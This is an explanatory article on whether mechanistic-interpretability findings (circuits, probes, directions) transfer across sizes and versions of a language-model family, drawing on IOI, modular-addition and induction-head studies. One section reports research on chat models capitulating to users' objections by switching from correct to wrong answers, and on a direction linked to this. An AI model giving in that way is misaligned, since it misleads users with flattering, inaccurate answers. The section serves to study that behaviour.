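# Why explanations of a language model's behaviour may not transfer to other sizes and versions of the same model family

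## Circuits, directions and model families

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal parts and what each one does. For a language model, the explanation might be a few dozen components that together pick the right name to end a sentence, or a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with giving in to an insistent user. Researchers usually work out an explanation in a single model, the source model. But developers release language models in families that share a name, a basic design and much of the training recipe, and that come in several sizes, often with a raw version and a chat version of each. Anyone who applies the explanation to another member of the family, the target model, needs some reason to think it still holds there, because a larger model in the family may arrive at the same answers differently.

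### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a residual stream. The stream holds one long vector of numbers for each token position, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If $x_i$ is the stream when it reaches layer $i$, and $y_i$ is the output of that layer's attention part, the stream becomes $x_i + y_i$.

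Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do the reading and writing. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it forms a query, compares it with a key at every earlier position, and copies in a value from wherever the match is strong (researchers say that the head "attends" to those positions). An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so an experimenter can switch off one head and leave the others running.

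What counts as "one head" depends on the model's design. In ordinary multi-head attention, head $i$ has its own queries, keys and values and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Q_iK_i^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V_i$, where $d$ is the size of the head's vectors. Many newer models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. With $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = h/n_{kv}$ query heads, and query head $i$ uses $K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$ and $V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads for the 7-billion-parameter model, so $r$ is 7. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) points out that removing one key-value head disturbs every query head that shares it. Head counts from Qwen2.5 and from a model with ordinary attention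 may therefore measure different things.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that reproduces most of a model's performance on one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most detailed examples, which concerns how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

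A short algorithm solves the task. Find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues matched these steps to groups of heads:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up that signal and steer the next group away from "John".
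- Name mover heads attend to the names and copy whatever they attend to into the output, which by now is mostly "Mary".

Four more classes of attention heads bring the circuit's total to 26. The claim about the algorithm is separate from the claim about the circuit, which matters for transfer because another model could follow the same steps with quite different heads.

Ablation is the cruder of the two standard tests of whether a head plays its supposed part. Researchers remove the component and see what the model can no longer do. The easiest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero, but later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They instead replaced each output with its average over reference sentences that had three unrelated names in place of "Mary", "John" and "John". This average keeps the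 information that a name belongs in that slot, but not which name it is. Researchers can also ablate everything outside the circuit so that it runs on its own. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely its performance then matches the whole model's.

Ablating a component can understate what it normally contributes. GPT-2 small contains backup name mover heads, which do little until an experimenter ablates the regular name mover heads, and then take over the copying. The well-known circuit that includes these heads is also incomplete. It failed the hardest tests in the paper that introduced it, and that paper does not break down the role of the MLP blocks, although the model cannot do the task once every MLP after the first layer is removed.

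Activation patching is gentler. It needs two runs of the same model. In the clean run the model reads the sentence above. In the corrupt run it reads the same sentence with the giver changed, "Mary gave a mango to", so that the right answer becomes "John". The experimenter then repeats the corrupt run, overwrites one head's output with the value it had in the clean run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and checks how far the prediction moves back towards "Mary". With the logit difference (LD) always taken as "Mary" minus "John", the normalised effect is

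$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

In a made-up example, the clean run gives 3, the corrupt run gives −2, and patching one head into the corrupt run gives 1. The effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so patching this head alone closes 60% of the gap. A head with no influence scores 0, one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1, and a negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards "John".

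Scores from two models can be compared at all only because they are divided by the gap. On this task, Venkatesh measured an average logit difference of 0.29 in Pythia-160M and 1.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A raw change of 0.25 would remove most of the difference in Pythia-160M but less than a fifth of it in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Wang and colleagues relied mainly on path patching, a finer version of patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. This let them separate heads that write the answer directly from heads that act through other heads. They could then work backwards from the output, finding first the name movers, then the heads that influence the name movers, and so on.

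### Directions and probes

The other kind of explanation uses directions, and is less specific about which parts of the model produce the behaviour. A direction is a vector in a model's activation space that researchers think represents a concept or a tendency. The further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the model is supposed to represent that concept or tendency. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts such a property from the activations. The weights of a linear probe are themselves a direction.

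In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked chat models factual questions, objected to the correct answers ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), and noted whether the model flipped to a wrong answer or held firm. For each question that produced both outcomes under different objections, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the average for "held" from the average for "flipped". They then averaged these differences over questions to get a candidate direction for giving in.

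They tested the candidate in two ways. First, does it predict flips on a question that played no part in building it? The measure here was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen hold; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-7B the direction reached 0.778. Second, does the model use it? Ablating a direction means subtracting from each activation $a$ its component along the unit vector $\hat d$:

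$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Doing this at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B cut flips from 17.8% to 13.0% of cases, a drop of 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). The interval excludes zero, but about three quarters of the flips remained.

A direction can pass one test and fail the other. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same method gave a direction with an AUROC of 0.632, well above what shuffled labels produced, but removing it had no detectable effect on flips. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but an intervention is needed to find out whether the model uses it.

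### What "family" covers

Models of different sizes in the same family can have different numbers of layers and attention heads, so a component in one may have no counterpart at the same position in another. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers with 16 query heads each, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 query heads each. "Layer 30, head 5" therefore exists only in the 3B model. Residual streams can also differ in width, and a direction from one model then has the wrong number of dimensions for the other.

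Two training runs of the same size can differ only in their seed, the random starting point. The resulting models have the same layer and head numbers, but there is no reason to expect head 5 in one to match head 5 in the other, because head outputs are added together and reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change the model's behaviour. Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during a single run, are more closely related because each develops from the one before. Fine-tuned versions are also more closely related to the original model, since they start from its finished weights and continue training on, say, conversations.

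Distillation makes a looser kind of relative. A small student model learns to imitate the next-token probabilities of a large teacher. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on an earlier generation of Google's open models, training minimises the following quantity at each position in the text:

$$-\sum_t q_t \log p_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the teacher's probability that the next token is $t$, $p_t$ is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula includes only outputs, so it doesn't require the student to compute them in the same way as the teacher.

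Published families mix these relationships, and readers cannot tell from a release's name which ones apply. Aamir and Bin Adil treat the Qwen2.5 sizes as separately pretrained. According to Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1B and 3B models by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B and then training what remained with the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. The relationships also varied within the previous Qwen generation. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 57B model built up from the 7B model, and a 0.5B model trained on a different, larger dataset than the other sizes.

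Finding the same mechanism in two models of a family is therefore more informative for some families than for others. If Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B share a mechanism, the smaller model may have inherited it from the larger, so the match is weak evidence that training tends to produce that mechanism. A match between two Qwen2.5 sizes is better evidence, though the two are not fully independent because they share a tokenizer and a training recipe. Inheritance does help someone who only wants to apply an explanation of the 8B Llama model to the 1B model.

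A few public suites make careful comparison possible. EleutherAI's Pythia is a series of models that share one design, with ordinary attention, at many sizes. The ones Venkatesh studied range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. PolyPythias adds Pythia training runs with other random seeds. Google's Gemma 3 is more recent, but Google trained every model in it by distillation (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). If the models shared a teacher, some of their similarities could come from it. Google also trained them on very different amounts of data, from 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model to 14 trillion for the 27B.

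The main reason to use Gemma 3 is the set of analysis tools that comes with it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders for every layer of five model sizes, from 270M to 27B parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned form. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a dictionary of many thousands, so a researcher can look for a concept's direction without knowing in advance what to probe for. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for the instruction-tuned models by adjusting those for the base models. This makes matching entries easy to find when comparing the two versions of a model, but some of the similarity comes from the dictionaries' shared starting point.

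### The universality hypothesis

The hope that explanations will transfer rests on an older conjecture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, where a feature is a direction that responds to some property of the input. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. The evidence came from four image-recognition networks of different design, which all had detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture. For a proper test, they wrote, a researcher would have to find matching features in several layers and then show that the weights connecting them match too, because two features can be correlated without being the same, as a fur detector and a dog detector would be.

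The strong form of the hypothesis is that different networks learn the same components, connected in the same circuits. Another model that completes the Mary and John sentence would then have its own duplicate token heads, inhibition heads and name movers. The weak form is that networks learn the same kind of solution, so the other model would also discard the repeated name, but perhaps with different components. Olah and colleagues imagined that the strongest version would allow a "periodic table" of features that researchers could recognise in every model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. They also considered intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over and others do not. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a later search for neurons that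 recur across training runs, still treats the extent of universality in language models as a basic open question.

Whether explanations transfer matters because detailed ones are hard to produce for large or closed models. Patching needs access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial systems, and tracing a circuit head by head takes a great many runs. Venkatesh adds that the field expects larger models to be harder to analyse and has favoured small ones for that reason. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, while the largest open Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion.

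## Why the same outputs can come from different mechanisms

Anyone who studies a small model in place of a large one hopes that models that behave alike also work alike, but training doesn't guarantee this. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. As in distillation, only the outputs count, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs have the same loss. Many training runs also include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours some solutions over others. But the penalty depends on the size of the weights, and quite different computations can incur about the same penalty.

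A network can fit its training examples by storing the answers or by learning a rule that produces them. Both solutions score equally well on those examples and give different outputs only on new inputs.

Nobody can list all the mechanisms that could make a language model behave in a given way, so researchers have studied how different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on small arithmetic tasks, where they can check every possible input and sometimes account for every neuron.

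### Harmless differences

Some differences between networks don't matter to an explanation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study a network with a single layer of $M$ hidden neurons, whose output for inputs $x$ and $y$ is

$$f(x,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_m\,\sigma(\langle h_x+h_y,\ \theta_m\rangle)$$

Here $h_x$ and $h_y$ are vectors that encode the inputs, $\theta_m$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $m$, and $\xi_m$ holds its outgoing weights. The function $\sigma$ is typically ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Reordering the neurons, like reordering the heads in a layer, does not change the output. He and colleagues used 512 neurons, so every solution has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 1,100 digits. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also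 leaves the output unchanged.

An explanation of one of these networks fits all the others after some relabelling. It may not transfer to networks that go through different steps, because no relabelling removes that difference.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 gives 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo $p = 59$. They trained the networks on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and kept only the runs that also got every remaining pair right. Some networks had ordinary attention, while others had constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight.

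In the networks the paper analyses, training placed the 59 numbers on a circle. The number $a$ sits at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where the frequency $w = 2\pi k/59$, for some whole number $k$, is the angle between one number and the next. A network can compute the sum of two numbers from their points on the circle in at least two ways.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found it in a transformer with ordinary attention. It relies on identities such as

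$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

which require the network to multiply something computed from $a$ by something computed from $b$. Attention can do this. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm gets by without that multiplication. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies somewhere inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is on, or in the paper's picture, which slice of the pizza. The midpoint's angle is half of the one needed. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, though, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, which doubles the angle again. The score for $c$ comes out as

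$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With $w = 2\pi/59$ and inputs 10 apart, the distance is about 0.86, so it reduces the score only slightly. With inputs 29 apart, which are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the distance falls to about 0.03. The midpoint is then almost at the centre, where all the lines meet, and the correct answer scores barely higher than its neighbours.

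A network can't rely on the Pizza at one frequency for this reason. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues examined had three main circles, with $k$ equal to 17, 3 and 44. Putting these values into the formula shows how the circles cover for one another:

| Difference $a-b$ | Factor at $k=17$ | Factor at $k=3$ | Factor at $k=44$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
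| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Each circle is nearly useless at some value of the difference $a-b$, but at least one other circle still gives a usable signal there. When Zhong and colleagues left this network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong at certain values of $a-b$. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary-attention network reached 100%.

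### How the researchers told them apart

Both networks answered every pair correctly, so Zhong and colleagues could not distinguish them by accuracy and used two other measures.

Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to a small change in the encoding of $a$ with how it responds to the same change in the encoding of $b$. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two encodings, so the responses should match. In the Clock, the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$, and the responses generally differ. The average similarity was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one.

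Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$. It compares the spread of scores among pairs with the same difference to the spread among all pairs. A low value means that $a-b$ accounts for most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

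The two networks give the same answers, but strictly speaking their outputs differ, because their logits follow different patterns. It therefore makes sense to compare two models' logits before examining their internals. The comparison can reveal that the mechanisms differ, but even identical logits wouldn't prove that they match.

### Width and attention strength

To find out what decides between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention. They replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

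$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $\alpha$, the attention rate, runs from 0 (constant) to 1 (ordinary). In one-layer networks of width 128, they mostly found the Pizza at low attention rates and the Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition. The gradual change in the measures near the boundary suggested to them that some networks were hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

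"The Clock and the Pizza" then varied the networks' width from 32 to 512. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. If that trend continued, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention, and at width 1,024 one did. This is about the clearest demonstration available that size can change an algorithm, because the task, the data and the type of attention all stayed the same, but the evidence is a single network, found after several tries. The paper's explanation is that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. That is plausible, but the paper didn't test it separately.

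### Group multiplication

The Clock and the Pizza appear under different conditions, so they don't show whether networks with the same design and data use the same mechanism. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied this question on a broader set of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. The tasks use mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that one can chain together and undo. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five objects form a group called $S_5$. Given two shuffles, the network has to name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Modular addition is a special case, where the operations are turns of the dial.

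The proposed algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to chaining operations, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For turns of a dial, the matrices can be rotations, with one representation for each frequency. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

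Chughtai and colleagues tested this on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and reported finding the same algorithm in every network. In one $S_5$ network, ablating the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product matrix in the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

But $S_5$ has several representations, and which ones a network learned varied from run to run. Across 50 seeds, most networks learned two, typically a one-dimensional representation that tracks whether a shuffle is even or odd and the four-dimensional standard representation. Others learned more, or different ones. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simpler representations, but found only a loose tendency to do so. They concluded that their results are evidence for the weak form of the universality hypothesis and against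 the strong form.

Some of this variation probably comes from the random starting weights. He et al. studied this effect in modular addition, where each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies and ends with one. They proved, for a simplified network, that the frequencies within a neuron compete during training. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its incoming and outgoing weights best aligned, grows fastest and crowds out the rest. With a different seed, different frequencies start out ahead. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) cautions against assuming, in explanations of this sort, that training has to find circular features because they can solve the task. The paper therefore starts from the statistics of the training data and works forward to the features.

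### Different explanations of the same network

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the experiment of Chughtai and colleagues for $S_5$ and $S_6$ and came to a different conclusion. On their account, the network sorts shuffles into cosets rather than multiplying matrices. Cosets are families such as "all shuffles that put object 5 in first place". A neuron for this family adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to one that depends on the second. The weights make the two numbers cancel if and only if the combined shuffle belongs to the family, so if the neuron fires, object 5 can't be in first place. The 25 combinations of object and place are together enough to identify any shuffle of five objects.

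The two teams disagree about how the same kind of network, trained in the same way, works. This may be a harder problem for transfer than networks learning different mechanisms. If two teams describe a source model and a larger model from the same family differently, the models may differ, or the teams may have noticed different things about the same mechanism. Stander and colleagues took from this that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about such conclusions, even for a task this simple.

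Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) propose another circuit in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and use a stricter check, the compact proof. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to guarantee that it reaches a certain accuracy, with less computation than running it on every input. An explanation that misses much of what the network does yields only a weak guarantee. Competing explanations can therefore be compared by the guarantees they yield, even if they use different mathematical language.

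McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and several frequencies narrow it down to one. McCracken and colleagues compare the shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of points one step further out at a time, which two programs can both implement while storing their data differently.

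Their description makes predictions that could fail, which matters because any description can cover every network if it is vague enough. It predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size, and their measurements over a wide range of sizes fit this well. It also assumes that first-layer neurons respond to each input roughly as a sine wave. In many of the settings they tested, replacing the real neurons with fitted sine waves did not reduce accuracy.

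In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group's input as a whole. In one Clock and one Pizza network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' repository, the inputs to the groups formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding the two encodings. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity.

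Their appendix makes the stronger claim harder to accept. They recomputed gradient symmetricity for every combination of inputs and answers, and measured how far its distribution differed between networks with ordinary and constant attention. On a scale where identical distributions score 0, the difference was 0.775, which they call "very strong". They also point out that some networks of the two types overlap on this measure, and that the types are much closer on distance irrelevance (0.21). The evidence for a common structure in the first layer is good, but it doesn't show that the outputs of the two types respond to their inputs in the same way.

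### Same at which level?

Two networks can match at one level and differ at another, which helps explain the disputes. The networks of Zhong and colleagues give the same answers and, if McCracken and colleagues are right, share an abstract strategy. They differ in how their confidence varies with the inputs and, at least to some degree, in how they combine those inputs. Similarly, two $S_5$ networks with different seeds may follow the same algorithm with different representations, and there is no reason to expect neuron 40 to do the same job in both.

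The level at which two networks need to match depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know which sums a network is most likely to get wrong when noise disturbs its activations needs to know whether its scores carry the Pizza's extra factor. Knowing that both networks narrow down the answer with several frequencies doesn't help. That abstract description may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a network has learned a general rule or a table of answers. Anyone who plans to ablate particular neurons needs the components to match, which can fail even between networks trained from different seeds.

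### Why size could change a mechanism

None of these experiments involves a language model, and most of the networks have one or two layers and perform a single task. The experiments suggest reasons why a larger model in the same family might work differently, but for language models these are only hypotheses.

One reason is that models differ in how much they can memorise. The $S_5$ network that Chughtai and colleagues followed through training first developed circuits that stored the training answers. It formed the general algorithm later, and the stored answers then faded. A larger model has more room for stored answers, so it might recall what a smaller one has to work out. Alternatively, a small model might have room only for a rough shortcut, while a larger one has room for the general rule.

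Models may also use different mechanisms because they differ in depth. A circuit is often a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before, as in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John sentences. A model with more layers can fit a longer chain, or spread the same chain differently across its layers. In the toy networks, the solutions vary with depth. Among the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained successfully, 34% arranged the numbers in circles. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 10%, 12% and 6%, and the researchers leave what the other networks do largely unexplained. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learns every available frequency, which is 29 on a dial of 59 numbers. When they added either another layer or a trainable encoding of the inputs, the number of frequencies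 dropped sharply, and they say they don't know why.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to changes in mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues found that their transformers consistently learned fewer representations than their simpler networks, although the transformers had more parameters.

Redundancy may matter most for the methods researchers use, such as ablation. In the network of He and colleagues, each neuron gives a noisy signal, and the network gets the right answer by combining signals from many neurons with the same frequency, which cancels their errors. A wider network has room for more of these neurons. If larger language models likewise have more spare copies of a component, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, ablating one copy will do less damage. A researcher who finds a crucial head in the small model might ablate its counterpart in the large one, see hardly any effect,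 and wrongly conclude that the large model uses a different algorithm.

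## State what is supposed to carry over

Before looking for a head's counterpart in a larger model, a researcher has to decide what would count as one. Suppose, hypothetically, that head 5 in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B writes the answer to a certain kind of question into the residual stream. The claim "layer 24, head 5 writes the answer" cannot carry over to Qwen2.5-7B as it stands. The 7B model also has a head 5 in layer 24, but head order is arbitrary, so any of that layer's 28 heads could do the same thing. The layer number means more, because layers run in sequence, but layer 24 is two thirds of the way through the 3B model's 36 layers and close to the end of the 7B model's 28. The looser claim that some head in the middle to late layers writes the answer has a clear meaning in both models, though it could be true of only one.

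Head numbers are comparable between two models only when one inherits its weights from the other. For example, head 5 in a chat model starts with the weights of head 5 in its base model, though further training may change what it does.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows a solution from neuroscience. No two brains have the same wiring, but neuroscientists still generalise about types of cell, because they can compare what the cells do, what they connect to and when they fire. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another. Applied to the made-up finding above, they give claims like these:

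| Correspondence | Sample claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Every model in the family has heads that write the answer. |
| Positional | These heads are always in layer 24 (absolute depth), or always about two thirds of the way through the model (relative depth). |
| Developmental | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Relational | They come in the layer right after the heads that find the relevant word. |
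| Configurational | Their weights always occupy the same region of weight space. |

Two circuits that do the same job are arguably the same circuit for most purposes, and Trott agrees that the functional claim is probably the only strictly necessary one. He still considers the other claims informative. If two circuits do the same job but appear at different points in training, we may be able to trace that difference to some other difference between the models. Two circuits that also match in timing or position are more convincingly the same.

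As with the toy networks, which claim matters depends on the purpose. For instance, a developer who wants to monitor one layer of the larger model needs the positional claim to hold.

### Which models the claim is about

A claim that goes beyond the source model is about a population of models, from which the source model is a sample. Trott defines a single model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. A finding about Qwen2.5-3B could therefore be meant to apply to the same model retrained from other seeds, to all sizes of Qwen2.5, or to all transformers trained on mostly similar text. Papers rarely specify which population they mean. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines reviewing a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, and asks what anyone could conclude from it about a model with a different seed, size or language.

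In a survey of people, a researcher can name the population and draw from it at random. Something similar is possible for the seeds of one model, because each new training run is a fresh draw. It is much less clear what a representative sample of language models in general would be. Nobody has a list of possible models to draw from, and existing models reflect what particular companies and laboratories wanted to build. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which has long drawn conclusions about human beings from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

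Most developers release neither extra seeds nor checkpoints, which makes the question hard to study. Trott argues that it is still important and that parts of it can be studied with less. For example, comparing positions doesn't require checkpoints. He also considers the view that interpretability, like a case history, aims only to describe one individual. The problem would disappear on that view, but he points out that researchers in the field seem to want general findings, such as universal circuits.

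A more practical objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuit in any new model, so nobody will have to extrapolate. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how those circuits resemble each other, and that being able to predict the resemblances would be a sign of progress. This is a good reason for the field to want a theory, but it is less persuasive for someone with full access to the target model, who would do better to rerun the analysis if that is feasible.

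### Which mechanisms are good candidates

Trott suggests two signs that a mechanism is likely to recur. First, its function should be close to the model's sequences of tokens and to its training objective of predicting the next token. Researchers should be wary of functions they have defined in advance using human concepts. Second, the mechanism should be a possible building block for something more abstract, so that finding it helps to explain behaviour people care about.

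His main example is the induction head. When a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position what the token before it was. At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the position where the recorded token is "Mrs" and copies the token at that position, "Dursley".

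Induction heads help directly with the training objective because text often repeats itself, and they can be described entirely in terms of tokens. Some attend to earlier tokens of the same type as well as to exact repeats. That could make them useful for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, although researchers disagree about how much they contribute to it. Trott notes that induction heads already satisfy four of his five correspondences. They do the same thing in models of many sizes, appear at similar points in training, depend on previous-token heads, and tend to occur at similar relative depths.

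Causal tests support the functional claim. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) found an induction circuit of three to six heads in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters, and ablating the circuit damaged induction each time.

The wording of a claim can determine whether it is true even of the source model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measured how much GPT-2 small gains from having seen a string of random tokens once before. The five heads with the induction attention pattern accounted for 60.8% of that gain. A group of 30 heads that included those five accounted for 94.7%, while random groups with the same number of heads in each layer accounted for about 2%. It is therefore fair to say that induction heads carry out the copying in GPT-2 small, but false to say that only they do.

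Wang found the group of 30 from the weights alone, by scoring how well the directions that one component writes line up with the directions that another reads. With $W$ for the writer's matrix, $R$ for the reader's, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ for the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

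By this score, the same previous-token head was the strongest writer into the keys of all five induction heads. Researchers can use the score to check a claim about how heads relate to each other without running the model on any text.

The configurational correspondence, which Trott describes as largely a matter of intuition, has much less evidence behind it. The closest support comes from another of Wang's experiments, which used one selection rule to pick two directions of the residual stream in each of six GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting both directions removed 82% to 96% of the copying in each model. But in the three Pythia models it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of only about 10.8 nats, so the deletion ruined nearly all of those models' ability to predict text. That makes it hard to call the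 directions specific to induction.

### Previous-token heads in Pythia

Trott tested his scheme on heads that attend to the previous token, a mechanism simple enough to appear in almost any model. He examined 36 models trained on the same data, nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 checkpoints per model. The test sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

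If $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

The sum starts at 2 because the first token has nothing before it. In a four-token sentence, a head that puts 90%, 60% and 90% of its attention on the previous token at positions 2, 3 and 4 scores 0.8. Trott then took the highest score of any head in each model at each checkpoint.

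In all four sizes, the best score started to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, out of a run of 143,000 steps. A single smooth curve relating the best score to the logarithm of the training step, fitted to all 36 models together, accounted for 95% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.95$). The trajectories of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of two different sizes 0.95. Any two curves that stay flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly if they rise at roughly the same time, so these correlations mainly show that the sizes and seeds share the timing of the rise. Researchers who have followed other circuits through training report similar timings.

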